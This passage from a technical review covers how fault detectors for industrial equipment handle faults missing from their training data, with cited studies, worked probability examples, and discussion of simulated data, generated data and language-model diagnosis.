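Li and colleagues also tested a real temperature-control system with two kinds of blockage, treating each in turn as the unknown. Their method averaged 99.7% accuracy, but one rival method averaged 99.5%, so these blockages were a less demanding test. In all the experiments, the operating modes in the test also appeared in training, so the results do not show what happens when a new fault occurs in a new mode.

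**Reactor coolant pumps.** Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions*, use reconstruction error for open-set recognition. They convert a pump shaft's vibration into images, one showing the path of the shaft's movement and two showing when the vibration repeats itself. The system has a separate autoencoder for each known state, so a reading from an unknown fault should produce large errors in all of them. The system combines the smallest error with the classifier's confidence to decide whether to reject the reading as unknown.

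The system learned normal operation and three known conditions from 800 simulated samples. It was 99.7% accurate on a simulated test set that included three unknown conditions, compared with 85.6% when it used only the image of the shaft's path. It was 99.0% accurate on data from a laboratory test rig, where the unknown fault was a shaft rubbing against another part. These figures combine known and unknown conditions, so they do not give the miss rate. The study used no data from a nuclear plant.

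**Ultrasonic welding.** Eslaminia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring*, tested a simpler rule on a machine that joins metal parts by vibrating them. They trained a small neural network on data from six known conditions, which combined new or worn tools with clean, contaminated or polished metal surfaces. For each condition, they summarised the network's internal features with principal component analysis and accepted readings within three standard deviations on every component. The system reports an unknown fault if a reading fits none of the six conditions.

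The researchers left all 90 samples from damaged tools out of the training data, and the system flagged every one. It classified 94% of the samples from known conditions correctly. If the 90 samples were independent, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 3.3% on the miss rate. But if they came from only one or a few damaged tools, they would be much weaker evidence about other damaged tools.

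### Were the unknown faults easy?

The chemical-plant results show how much the choice of unknown fault matters. Every method was more than 91% accurate when the unknown fault was the loss of a feed, so a study that used only that fault would have found little difference between them. Most of the methods often failed on the other two faults.

Damaged tools may also have been an easy test. Eslaminia and colleagues point out that a sudden breakage can produce a different kind of failure from gradual wear. Very slight damage, which might look like ordinary wear, would be a harder test. The researchers report that the method also worked with other unknown conditions, but they give no separate miss rate for slight damage.

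The three unknown conditions in the pump study's simulated test were new to the system, but most of their components had appeared in training or tuning. Two of the conditions combined oil whirl, an instability of the shaft in its bearing, with an unbalanced shaft. The training data included unbalance, and Kim and colleagues had used oil whirl alone as an unknown fault when tuning the system. The third condition, combined misalignment, was related to another fault used in tuning.

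Many bearing studies test on unknown faults that resemble the known ones. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (Zhu, Long and Yuan, 2026) tested open-set recognition at speeds and loads that differed from those in training. In one dataset, every unknown fault combined damage to a bearing's inner and outer rings, and the training data included each kind of damage separately. In another, some unknown faults were larger or smaller versions of a known defect.

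Such faults may be hard to *reject*, because a system may confuse them with the known faults they resemble, but it would still raise an alarm. A good test of missed faults needs unknown faults that resemble healthy operation, like the line faults that the isolation forest missed.

Zhu and colleagues reject a reading if its distance to the nearest known state is more than 0.3 times its distance to the second nearest. This can catch mild faults that lie between healthy operation and a severe fault, but it would reject about 45% of healthy readings if applied directly to the two-sensor machine. The rule depends on training the network to map each known state to a small region of its feature space. That training can also place a mild fault among the healthy readings, where the rule can miss it.

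### Why no detector works against every fault

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs without any examples of them. They call the problem *learnable* for a given set of situations if one training method approaches the best possible error in every situation as its training data grow:

E[R(A(S))] − inf R(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

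Here A(S) is the detector that method A produces from a set S of n familiar examples, and R is a detector's average error. The term inf R(h) is the lowest error that any detector h of the permitted kind can achieve.

They prove that no method can do this in every situation. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar readings may overlap. Suppose a mild fault in the two-sensor machine has its mean at either (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the developer has only healthy data. The best detector raises an alarm when x₂ is above 0.5 if the mean is (0, 1), and when x₂ is below −0.5 if the mean is (0, −1). In each case, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 30.9%.

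The healthy data are identical in the two cases, so they cannot show which detector to use, and collecting more of them would not help. A detector that raises an alarm on both sides would miss only 24.2% of either fault's readings but would give false alarms on 61.7% of healthy ones.

Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition. The problem is learnable only if a single detector can come as close as possible to the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate at the same time. This is usually impossible when healthy and faulty readings overlap. They also prove that learning can fail even without overlap, and conclude that developers should not expect one method to work everywhere.

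*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows which extra assumptions make the problem solvable. One is that every unfamiliar reading lies more than a known distance g from the healthy region. A detector can then accept any reading within g of a healthy training example and raise an alarm for any other. It never misses a fault, and its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as more healthy examples fill in the region.

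If the healthy region also has a known maximum size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Suppose each sensor has a healthy range of 10 units and g is 1. A simple way to guarantee enough examples is to divide the healthy range into cells small enough that any two points in a cell are within g of each other, then collect examples from every cell that healthy readings commonly reach. This takes up to 225 cells for two sensors and up to about 4 × 10²⁵ for sixteen. Sensors on real machines tend to move together, so their readings fill only a small part of this space, which is why healthy-data detectors can still work in practice.

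Garov and Chaudhuri also prove guarantees for cases where either the healthy or the unfamiliar readings have a smooth distribution and the two do not overlap. But a fault that develops gradually starts with almost healthy readings, so it satisfies neither the gap assumption nor the no-overlap requirement. These guarantees are more relevant to sudden, severe faults than to mild ones.

### Running two detectors side by side

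A supervised detector and one trained only on healthy data can miss different faults, so a developer can run both and raise an alarm when either does. If their errors were independent, the combined miss rate would be the product of the two miss rates. The actual benefit depends on how often they miss the same readings.

The table combines the two detectors from the two-sensor machine, each set to 1% false alarms.

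| State and mean | Error | Supervised | Distance | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (0, 0) | False alarms | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Known fault (4, 0) | Misses | 4.7% | 13.3% | 4.6% |
| Unseen fault (3, 3) | Misses | 25.0% | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| Unseen fault (0, 4) | Misses | 99.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Mild unseen fault (0, 1) | Misses | 99.0% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

The combination does at least as well as the better detector on every fault, but it barely helps with the mild fault at (0, 1), which both detectors miss. It also raises more false alarms. If the developer made both detectors stricter to bring the combined false-alarm rate back to 1%, the combination would miss about 7% of readings from the known fault and 18% from the fault at (0, 4).

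The grid pipeline that uses an isolation forest combines detectors in this way. After training the forest, the researchers train a supervised detector for each fault type that the forest detects less than half the time. On the simulated grid with seven lines, this raised the share of line faults detected from 0.9% to 98.5%. False alarms rose from 1.5% to 5.3% of healthy samples.

The paper's headline result is that accuracy on line faults, meaning faults both detected and correctly named, rose from 31.3% to 95.8%. In its step-by-step results, the version with 31.3% accuracy already included the supervised detector. Accuracy reached 95.8% with the complete pipeline, after the researchers added measurements of the imbalance that current flowing to ground can cause. The change in detection rate is therefore better evidence of what the supervised detector contributed.

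On a second simulated dataset, the forest detected only 45.3% of short circuits between two wires. A supervised detector detected 100%, with an overall false-alarm rate of 0.31%. *A Hybrid Two-Stage Machine Learning Pipeline for Fault Detection and Classification* also reports that models trained on one dataset performed near chance on the other.

In both cases, the researchers needed labelled examples to find and correct the forest's weakness. If the data had contained no line faults, the forest would still have missed them, and nobody would have known to train a second detector.

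A developer can also run a learned detector alongside a conventional protective relay, which helps most when the two use different evidence. For example, a relay that responds only to high current can miss a fallen wire on dry ground, while a detector that has learned the irregular waveform of an electric arc may catch it. A learned detector that relies mainly on the size of the current would probably miss it too.

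Adding a relay does not correct a learned detector's false alarms. In the EvEMTBench experiments, a system that raised an alarm when either the simple current threshold or a random forest did would have kept all the forests' false alarms. Requiring both to agree would have removed many of them, but the system would then have missed every fault that either one missed.

Operators can limit the damage from a learned detector's errors by letting the relay trip the breaker on its own and sending the detector's alarms to staff. The detector then cannot stop the relay from tripping the breaker, and its false alarms lead to unnecessary checks instead of power cuts. This works when staff have time to respond, but a severe short circuit that the relay misses would need an automatic backup.

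## What more labelled data can and cannot fix

Labelled examples work well for the faults they cover. In *FactoryNet*, Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues (2026) recorded two kinds of industrial robot arm while deliberately causing faults such as collisions and added weight. Detectors trained and tested on recordings from the same session recognised fault types that appeared in the training data, but performed near chance on others. Labelled line faults made a similar difference to the grid pipeline with the isolation forest.

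Labelled examples of an unseen fault would therefore help a detector catch it, but many faults are too rare to provide them, and others are recorded as normal operation when they occur.

### More rows or new strata

Extra examples of a well-covered fault may add very little. Basnet and Sen (2026), in *Robust Fault Detection and Classification in Power Systems*, simulated five types of short circuit on a small grid, with about 10,000 samples of each type and of normal operation. All six of their models detected faults with more than 99% accuracy. The best, a neural network whose training penalises violations of Ohm's law, kept its high accuracy when trained on anything from 1% of the data (about 100 samples of each type) to 60%. None of these tests involved a fault type missing from the training data.

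A very large dataset can still cover few faults, buildings and climates. *LBNL Fault Detection and Diagnostics Data Sets* (Granderson, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated chiller plant with a year of minute-by-minute data for each of 21 faulty cases and one healthy case, or about 11.6 million rows. But the 21 faulty cases cover only seven faults, none of them a refrigerant fault, and all are in one office building with typical Chicago weather. Another ten years of the same simulation would not help a developer detect refrigerant leaks.

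New machines can also count as new strata, as the bearing tests showed. But more variety does not always help. When Petersen and colleagues added recordings from other sessions, fault detection on the robots did not improve. A recording's program, day and speed partly predicted whether it contained a fault, so a detector trained on several sessions could learn to recognise those conditions instead of the fault.

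Labels also cannot supply information that the sensors don't record. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* rates how well existing measurements could reveal each of 73 faults early. The rating is high for 50 faults, low for 16 and unknown for seven. The substations record data every ten minutes, so a valve that oscillates briefly between two readings leaves no trace in the data, and labelling more such cases would not help a detector find them.

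Choosing a different measurement can matter more than adding examples. In another test, Petersen and colleagues trained networks on data from a healthy robot to predict its measurements from its commanded motion, and used the prediction error to detect faults. The area under the curve averaged 94.8% when the networks predicted torque, but only 61.3% when they predicted joint position and speed.

### How long a rare fault takes to appear

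Suppose a fault occurs once per 1,000 machine-years, where a machine-year is one machine running for one year. If the rate is constant and occurrences are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in T machine-years is

1 − e^(−T/1000)

This reaches 95% at about 3,000 machine-years, which takes a fleet of 500 machines six years. The chance of seeing at least k examples follows from the Poisson distribution:

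1 − Σⱼ e^(−T/1000) (T/1000)ʲ / j!, with j running from 0 to k − 1

| Examples needed | Machine-years for a 95% chance | Fleet of 500 | Fleet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 6 years | 0.3 years |
| 5 | 9,200 | 18 years | 0.9 years |
| 30 | 39,500 | 79 years | 4 years |

An owner of 500 machines who wanted 30 examples would wait about 80 years, far longer than most machines last. A manufacturer that monitored 10,000 machines could collect them in four years if somebody noticed and correctly diagnosed each fault.

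The wait is longer if the detector needs examples of each form the fault can take. With four severities and three seasons, all equally common, each of the 12 combinations occurs once per 12,000 machine-years. A 95% chance of seeing every combination takes about 65,500 machine-years, or 131 years for the fleet of 500. The wait is shorter for a fault that develops slowly, because one machine may pass through several severities and seasons before anyone repairs it. But with four severities and three seasons each, the 469 fault types in the library of Chen and colleagues would make 5,628 combinations to cover, before counting different loads, control modes or machine models.

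Oelhaf and colleagues warn in their scoping review that some fault types may never occur during the recording period. They add that lost communication or a full memory buffer can corrupt grid recordings during a fault, which may leave them unusable.

### Estimating how many future faults will be new

A fault log contains some information about the types missing from it. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of types that occur exactly once:

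P(next fault is of an unseen type) ≈ n₁ / n

The share of future faults that will be of unseen types is about n₁/n, where n is the number of logged faults and n₁ is the number of types seen only once. For example, if 8 of 500 logged faults are of types seen only once, about 1.6% of future faults will be of unseen types.

To see why, we can remove one fault from the log and treat it as the next one to arrive. Its type would be new only if it appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 8 of the 500 faults. The estimate is rough when few types appear exactly once. A similar fleet could easily have logged four such types or 13, which would give estimates of 0.8% or 2.6%.

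The estimate can be higher for small logs. The district heating data contain 73 faults from 93 substations, with a combined 239 years of recordings, and several fault types occur only once. Each of those types adds 1.4 percentage points to the estimate, so five of them would put it at 6.8%. Because some types had only one example, the researchers tuned their models without setting aside a separate test set, and they acknowledge that this may have made the results look too good.

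The estimate assumes that future faults come from the same mix as the logged ones. A new refrigerant, a software update or a hotter climate could introduce faults that no one could predict from the old log.

The number of rare fault types also depends on what counts as a type. Crowe, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings*, collected reports on building equipment from seven data providers. They found 1,563 fault names and merged them into 182. Without merging, one fault recorded under three names could look like three rare types.

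Dividing the log more finely lowers a developer's confidence. Suppose 150 of the 500 faults are each the only example of its combination of type, severity and season. About 30% of future faults will then have an unseen combination, even though only 1.6% will be of an unseen type.

### Faults recorded as normal

Technicians usually inspect equipment after an alarm or a complaint. A fault that causes neither is recorded as normal operation, and a detector trained on those records learns to ignore it. If a developer retrains the detector using labels from its own alarms, every fault it missed is added to the training data as an example of normal operation.

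Suppose a mild form of the known fault in the two-sensor machine raises x₁ by 2 instead of 4 and nobody notices it, so 10% of the readings labelled healthy come from mildly faulty machines. The developer sets the threshold so that 1% of the readings labelled healthy raise an alarm.

| | Correct labels | Mild faults labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for x₁ | 2.33 | 3.31 |
| False alarms on truly healthy readings | 1% | 0.05% |
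| Misses, severe fault | 4.7% | 24% |
| Misses, mild fault | 63% | 90% |

The wrong labels make the detector miss both mild faults and more severe ones. About 96% of the alarms the developer counts as false come from mild faults. If the test set has the same labelling errors, a detector that caught more of the mild faults would get a worse score.

The district heating labels come from customers' reports. The researchers' preferred model detected 60% of the faults before a customer reported them, but that figure excludes faults that nobody reported. The researchers suggest checking the supposedly normal periods by eye for unreported faults.

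Other records have different weaknesses. *Learning-Based Real-Time Event Identification Using Rich Real PMU Data* (2020) uses 6,767 labelled events from three large power grids, but the event type was blank for 634 of them (9.4%). The researchers checked the labels against protective relay records, which makes the labels more trustworthy but cannot confirm a fault that no relay recorded. Event categories also differ between the grids, so the researchers could not pool the data, which is the usual way to collect more examples of a rare fault.

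Sometimes event logs do not record times precisely enough to label the data. *Learning Latent Interactions for Event classification via Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes grid logs that give times only to within minutes, while its model analyses two-second windows, 30 of which fit in a single minute. A window cut from the wrong moment could put a fault label on healthy data, so the researchers used a statistical method to locate each event more precisely.

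Repair records can also be ambiguous. In some cases handled by *HardwareDx* (2026), a system for diagnosing faulty computers in data centres, a technician had removed and refitted several parts at once. The computer then worked again, but nobody knew which part had been at fault. *HardwareDx* therefore predicts which repair will work instead of which part has failed. This avoids guessing the cause, but the system still learns only from failures that led to a repair.

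### Inspecting machines at random

Finding the faults a detector misses requires inspecting equipment it reports as normal. Inspecting the most uncertain cases first finds some missed faults efficiently, but it leaves out cases that the detector confidently reports as normal. A random sample gives every machine the same chance of inspection and provides an estimate of how common missed faults are.

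The rule of three also gives the number of inspections needed to find a missed fault. If a share r of the machines reported as normal are faulty, about 3/r random inspections of those machines give a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty machine.

| Faulty share of machines reported as normal | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

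The share of faulty machines among those a detector reports as normal can be much lower than its miss rate. In a fleet of 10,000 machines with 200 faulty ones, a detector that misses half the faults has a miss rate of 50%, but only about 1% of the machines it reports as normal are faulty. An inspector would have to check about 300 of those machines, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding a missed fault, or 427 if the inspector recognises only 70% of faults.

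Oelhaf and colleagues included such cases when they tested their rule-based detector on recordings from the French grid. They reviewed 300 recordings by hand, including some that the detector had rejected and a random sample. Their published error rates imply that about 4% of the rejected recordings they reviewed contained a fault. The detector rejected 6,094 recordings in the full archive, so it may have missed about 250 faults. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers did not select all of the reviewed recordings at random.

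Crowe and colleagues suspect that missed faults are not a major practical problem in buildings, because monitoring software already reports so many faults. On an average day, 40% of the air handling units in their data had at least one reported fault. This is a reasonable point about priorities, since staff who cannot keep up with existing alarms would gain little from more.

However, many faults can go unreported even when a program produces many reports, because each program checks only for the faults in its own library. A program could report dozens of faulty sensors and still miss every leaking valve. In their statistics for each fault, Crowe and colleagues had to exclude equipment whose software could not detect that fault. They also visited some of the buildings and found, preliminarily, that the reports gave a generally accurate picture of how common faults are.

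### Faults made on test rigs

Engineers can cause rare faults instead of waiting for them. Petersen and colleagues recorded 10,662 robot tasks in about seven weeks, and 72% of the tasks contained one of 27 types of deliberate fault.

Faults made deliberately may be easier to detect than natural ones. *A comprehensive review on convolutional neural network in machine fault diagnosis* (2020) discusses a bearing dataset whose creators cut the defects with electric sparks. It warns that these defects differ from natural damage and that many are easy to detect, so good results can create false confidence.

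*Few-Shot Bearing Fault Diagnosis Based on Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020) tests how well fault diagnosis carries over from artificial to real damage. It reports that an existing transfer method was clearly less accurate on real damage. The paper's own method, which is trained on many small tasks so that it can learn a new fault from a few examples, did about as well on real damage as on artificial damage.

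The method still needs a few examples of the real fault. For a fault that occurs once per 1,000 machine-years, needing five examples instead of 30 would cut the wait in a fleet of 500 machines from 79 years to 18.

### Simulated faults

A simulator can produce any fault its developers know how to model, but a detector may not recognise the same fault in real equipment, as Huang and colleagues found with their air handling unit.

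The robot experiments had a similar result. Detectors that Petersen and colleagues trained on simulated faults found no sign of faults in the real robots, even after the researchers matched the overall distributions of simulated and real features. They then adjusted the simulator to reproduce how one fault, a change in the weight the robot carries, affects one robot's motor current. For that fault, the area under the curve rose from 0.61 to between 0.91 and 0.98. But the adjustment required real recordings of the fault, so a developer could not have made it for a fault that nobody had recorded. The improvement also did not carry over to the other robot.

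Choosing which simulated faults to keep can also make a dataset too easy. Petersen and colleagues discarded 5,138 of 37,500 simulated fault runs because the fault left no measurable trace. This ensures that every fault label corresponds to a physical effect but, as they acknowledge, also favours faults that are easier to detect.

Small differences between simulated and real data can mislead a detector. *Onnes* (2026) describes a simulator of the refrigerators that cool quantum computers. Its noise levels and the correlations between its sensors match the real equipment to within a few per cent, yet a classifier could tell simulated readings from real ones perfectly.

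Because healthy data are plentiful, a developer may be tempted to combine real healthy data with simulated faults. The detector can then separate the two groups by learning to tell simulated data from real data. It would score perfectly on data of the same kind, but it could classify a fault in a real machine as healthy because the fault data would also be real.

Checking a fault simulator requires the real fault data it is meant to replace. *A Synthetic Multivariate Refrigerator Time-Series Dataset for Predictive Maintenance* (2026) presents simulated failures for 27 refrigerators, but these cannot be validated against real failures until sufficiently detailed records are available.

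Simulated faults seem to work better when they are added to real examples than when they replace them. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a literature review, describes a study that mixed simulated faults with a small number of real ones. Models trained on the mixture were more accurate than models trained on measured, simulated or artificially generated data alone.

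### Generated examples

Developers can also generate new examples from existing ones. A common method called SMOTE picks two similar examples of a rare fault and creates a new one between them. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network learns to produce artificial examples while another learns to tell them from real ones, and training continues until the two kinds are hard to tell apart.

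Both methods mostly rebalance the known fault types. If all the faulty readings in the two-sensor machine lie around (4, 0), the generated ones will too, and the detector will still have no examples of a different fault that produces readings around (0, 4).

*Fault diagnosis method for data imbalance in chiller systems* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested an adversarial network on the chiller data from the earlier experiments, using two classifiers to filter out poor artificial samples. The gains in the table are the paper's reported figures, interpreted as percentage points.

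| Real fault samples | Accuracy without generated samples | Accuracy with generated samples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74.0% | 81.6% |
| 50 | 89.6% | 91.9% |

Generated samples helped most when real ones were scarcest, but adding 30 more real samples raised accuracy about twice as much as adding the generated ones.

*F2GAN* (2025) reports a more favourable result for small grids that rely heavily on inverters. Models trained with generated data identified the type and location of every external fault on a test bench. However, a real-time simulator produced these faults, and the study left faults inside the inverters to future work.

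Useful fault data can be hard to generate for real equipment. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* describes an earlier project that tried three ways of generating data from a large private collection of substation records. The artificial faults were not reliable enough to train detectors. Transferring the signs of a fault to other data was difficult because faults varied so much and samples were so scarce.

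### Diagnosing a fault from its description

*Zero-shot diagnosis* uses a description of a new fault in place of examples. In one approach, a model is trained on known faults to recognise separate symptoms, such as high pressure or low water flow. An engineer then lists the symptoms expected from a new fault, and the system looks for that combination.

A model can recognise an unseen fault from a description of its symptoms only if the faults in its training data cover those symptoms. An engineer could describe a refrigerant leak as low condenser pressure with normal water flow. But if every fault in the training data raises the pressure, the model has no example of a low-pressure fault to learn from.

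*S2S-FDD* (2026) presents a method that needs no fault data. It turns sensor readings into sentences about trends, repeating patterns and deviations, which a language model then uses to work through a branching series of diagnostic steps. The language model can draw on general knowledge of how equipment fails, which a detector trained only on sensor data lacks.

Translating the data into words could easily lose the evidence of a mild fault. For the air handling unit with the 2 °C heating-valve leak, sentences that reported only a normal supply temperature and valve position would describe a healthy unit. There is also no description to compare with for a fault that nobody has thought of.

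### Language models and pretrained models

Researchers have also used language models directly on building data. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies, nine of them mainly about detecting and diagnosing faults. Six of the nine used historical data from real buildings, but none tested a system in live operation.

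In one of these studies, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on labelled examples from the air-handling data that Tan and colleagues also used. The model's accuracy rose from 29.5% to nearly 100%. Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa calculated that the original model had missed 75% of the faults and raised false alarms on 13% of healthy cases. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so its score before fine-tuning is weak evidence of what they could do.

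The fine-tuned model also stayed above 98% accuracy on data from other air handling units, but it needed separate fine-tuning for chillers and for the terminal units that control air flow to individual rooms. The labels helped with new machines of the same kind, but the results do not show whether the model would detect a fault type missing from its fine-tuning data.

A language model can also write the detector. In *Physics-Informed Large Language Models for HVAC Anomaly Detection with Autonomous Rule Generation*, a model writes detection rules as short programs. The system scores the rules on labelled data, and the model then combines and revises the best ones. The final rules caught 85.9% of faults, and 96.8% of their alarms were correct. The scoring inflates these figures by counting a whole fault as detected if a rule flags any moment of it.

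An engineer can read and correct such rules, which is an advantage over a neural network. But the labelled data still determine which rules the system keeps. As in ordinary training, a rule that would catch an unseen fault does not score higher for it, and the system may discard the rule if it raises a few false alarms.

Two other language-model methods in the same comparison did much worse. One caught 83.5% of faults, but only 4.5% of its alarms were correct. The other caught 50.2%, with 1.2% of its alarms correct.

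Pretraining on many sensor datasets is another way to cover more machines and conditions. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) tests one such model on conditions absent from its training. On one dataset, the model was 100% accurate under four new conditions but only 54.5% accurate under a fifth, and an adaptation step lowered that to 39.1%. The study concludes that the model handles intermediate or slightly different conditions well but degrades under more distant ones, and that high speeds and heavy loads may require some labelled examples.

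None of the studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed applied a language model to fault detection in heat pumps, although their search covered only peer-reviewed work indexed by the end of March 2026. A heat pump uses the same kind of refrigerant cycle as a chiller but can also heat a building. In cold weather, it may sometimes have to reverse the cycle to melt ice on its outdoor coil. Chiller data contain no examples of this normal behaviour, so a model built on them could mistake defrosting for a fault or a real fault for defrosting. Neubauer and colleagues warn of explanations that sound plausible but are physically wrong.

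Labelled examples of heat-pump faults would be slow to collect. Crowe and colleagues cite a review that found 129 faults of 48 types in 53 large heat pumps, an average of fewer than three per type. Neubauer and colleagues call for a dedicated test dataset with labelled defrost cycles and measurements of the refrigerant's state.
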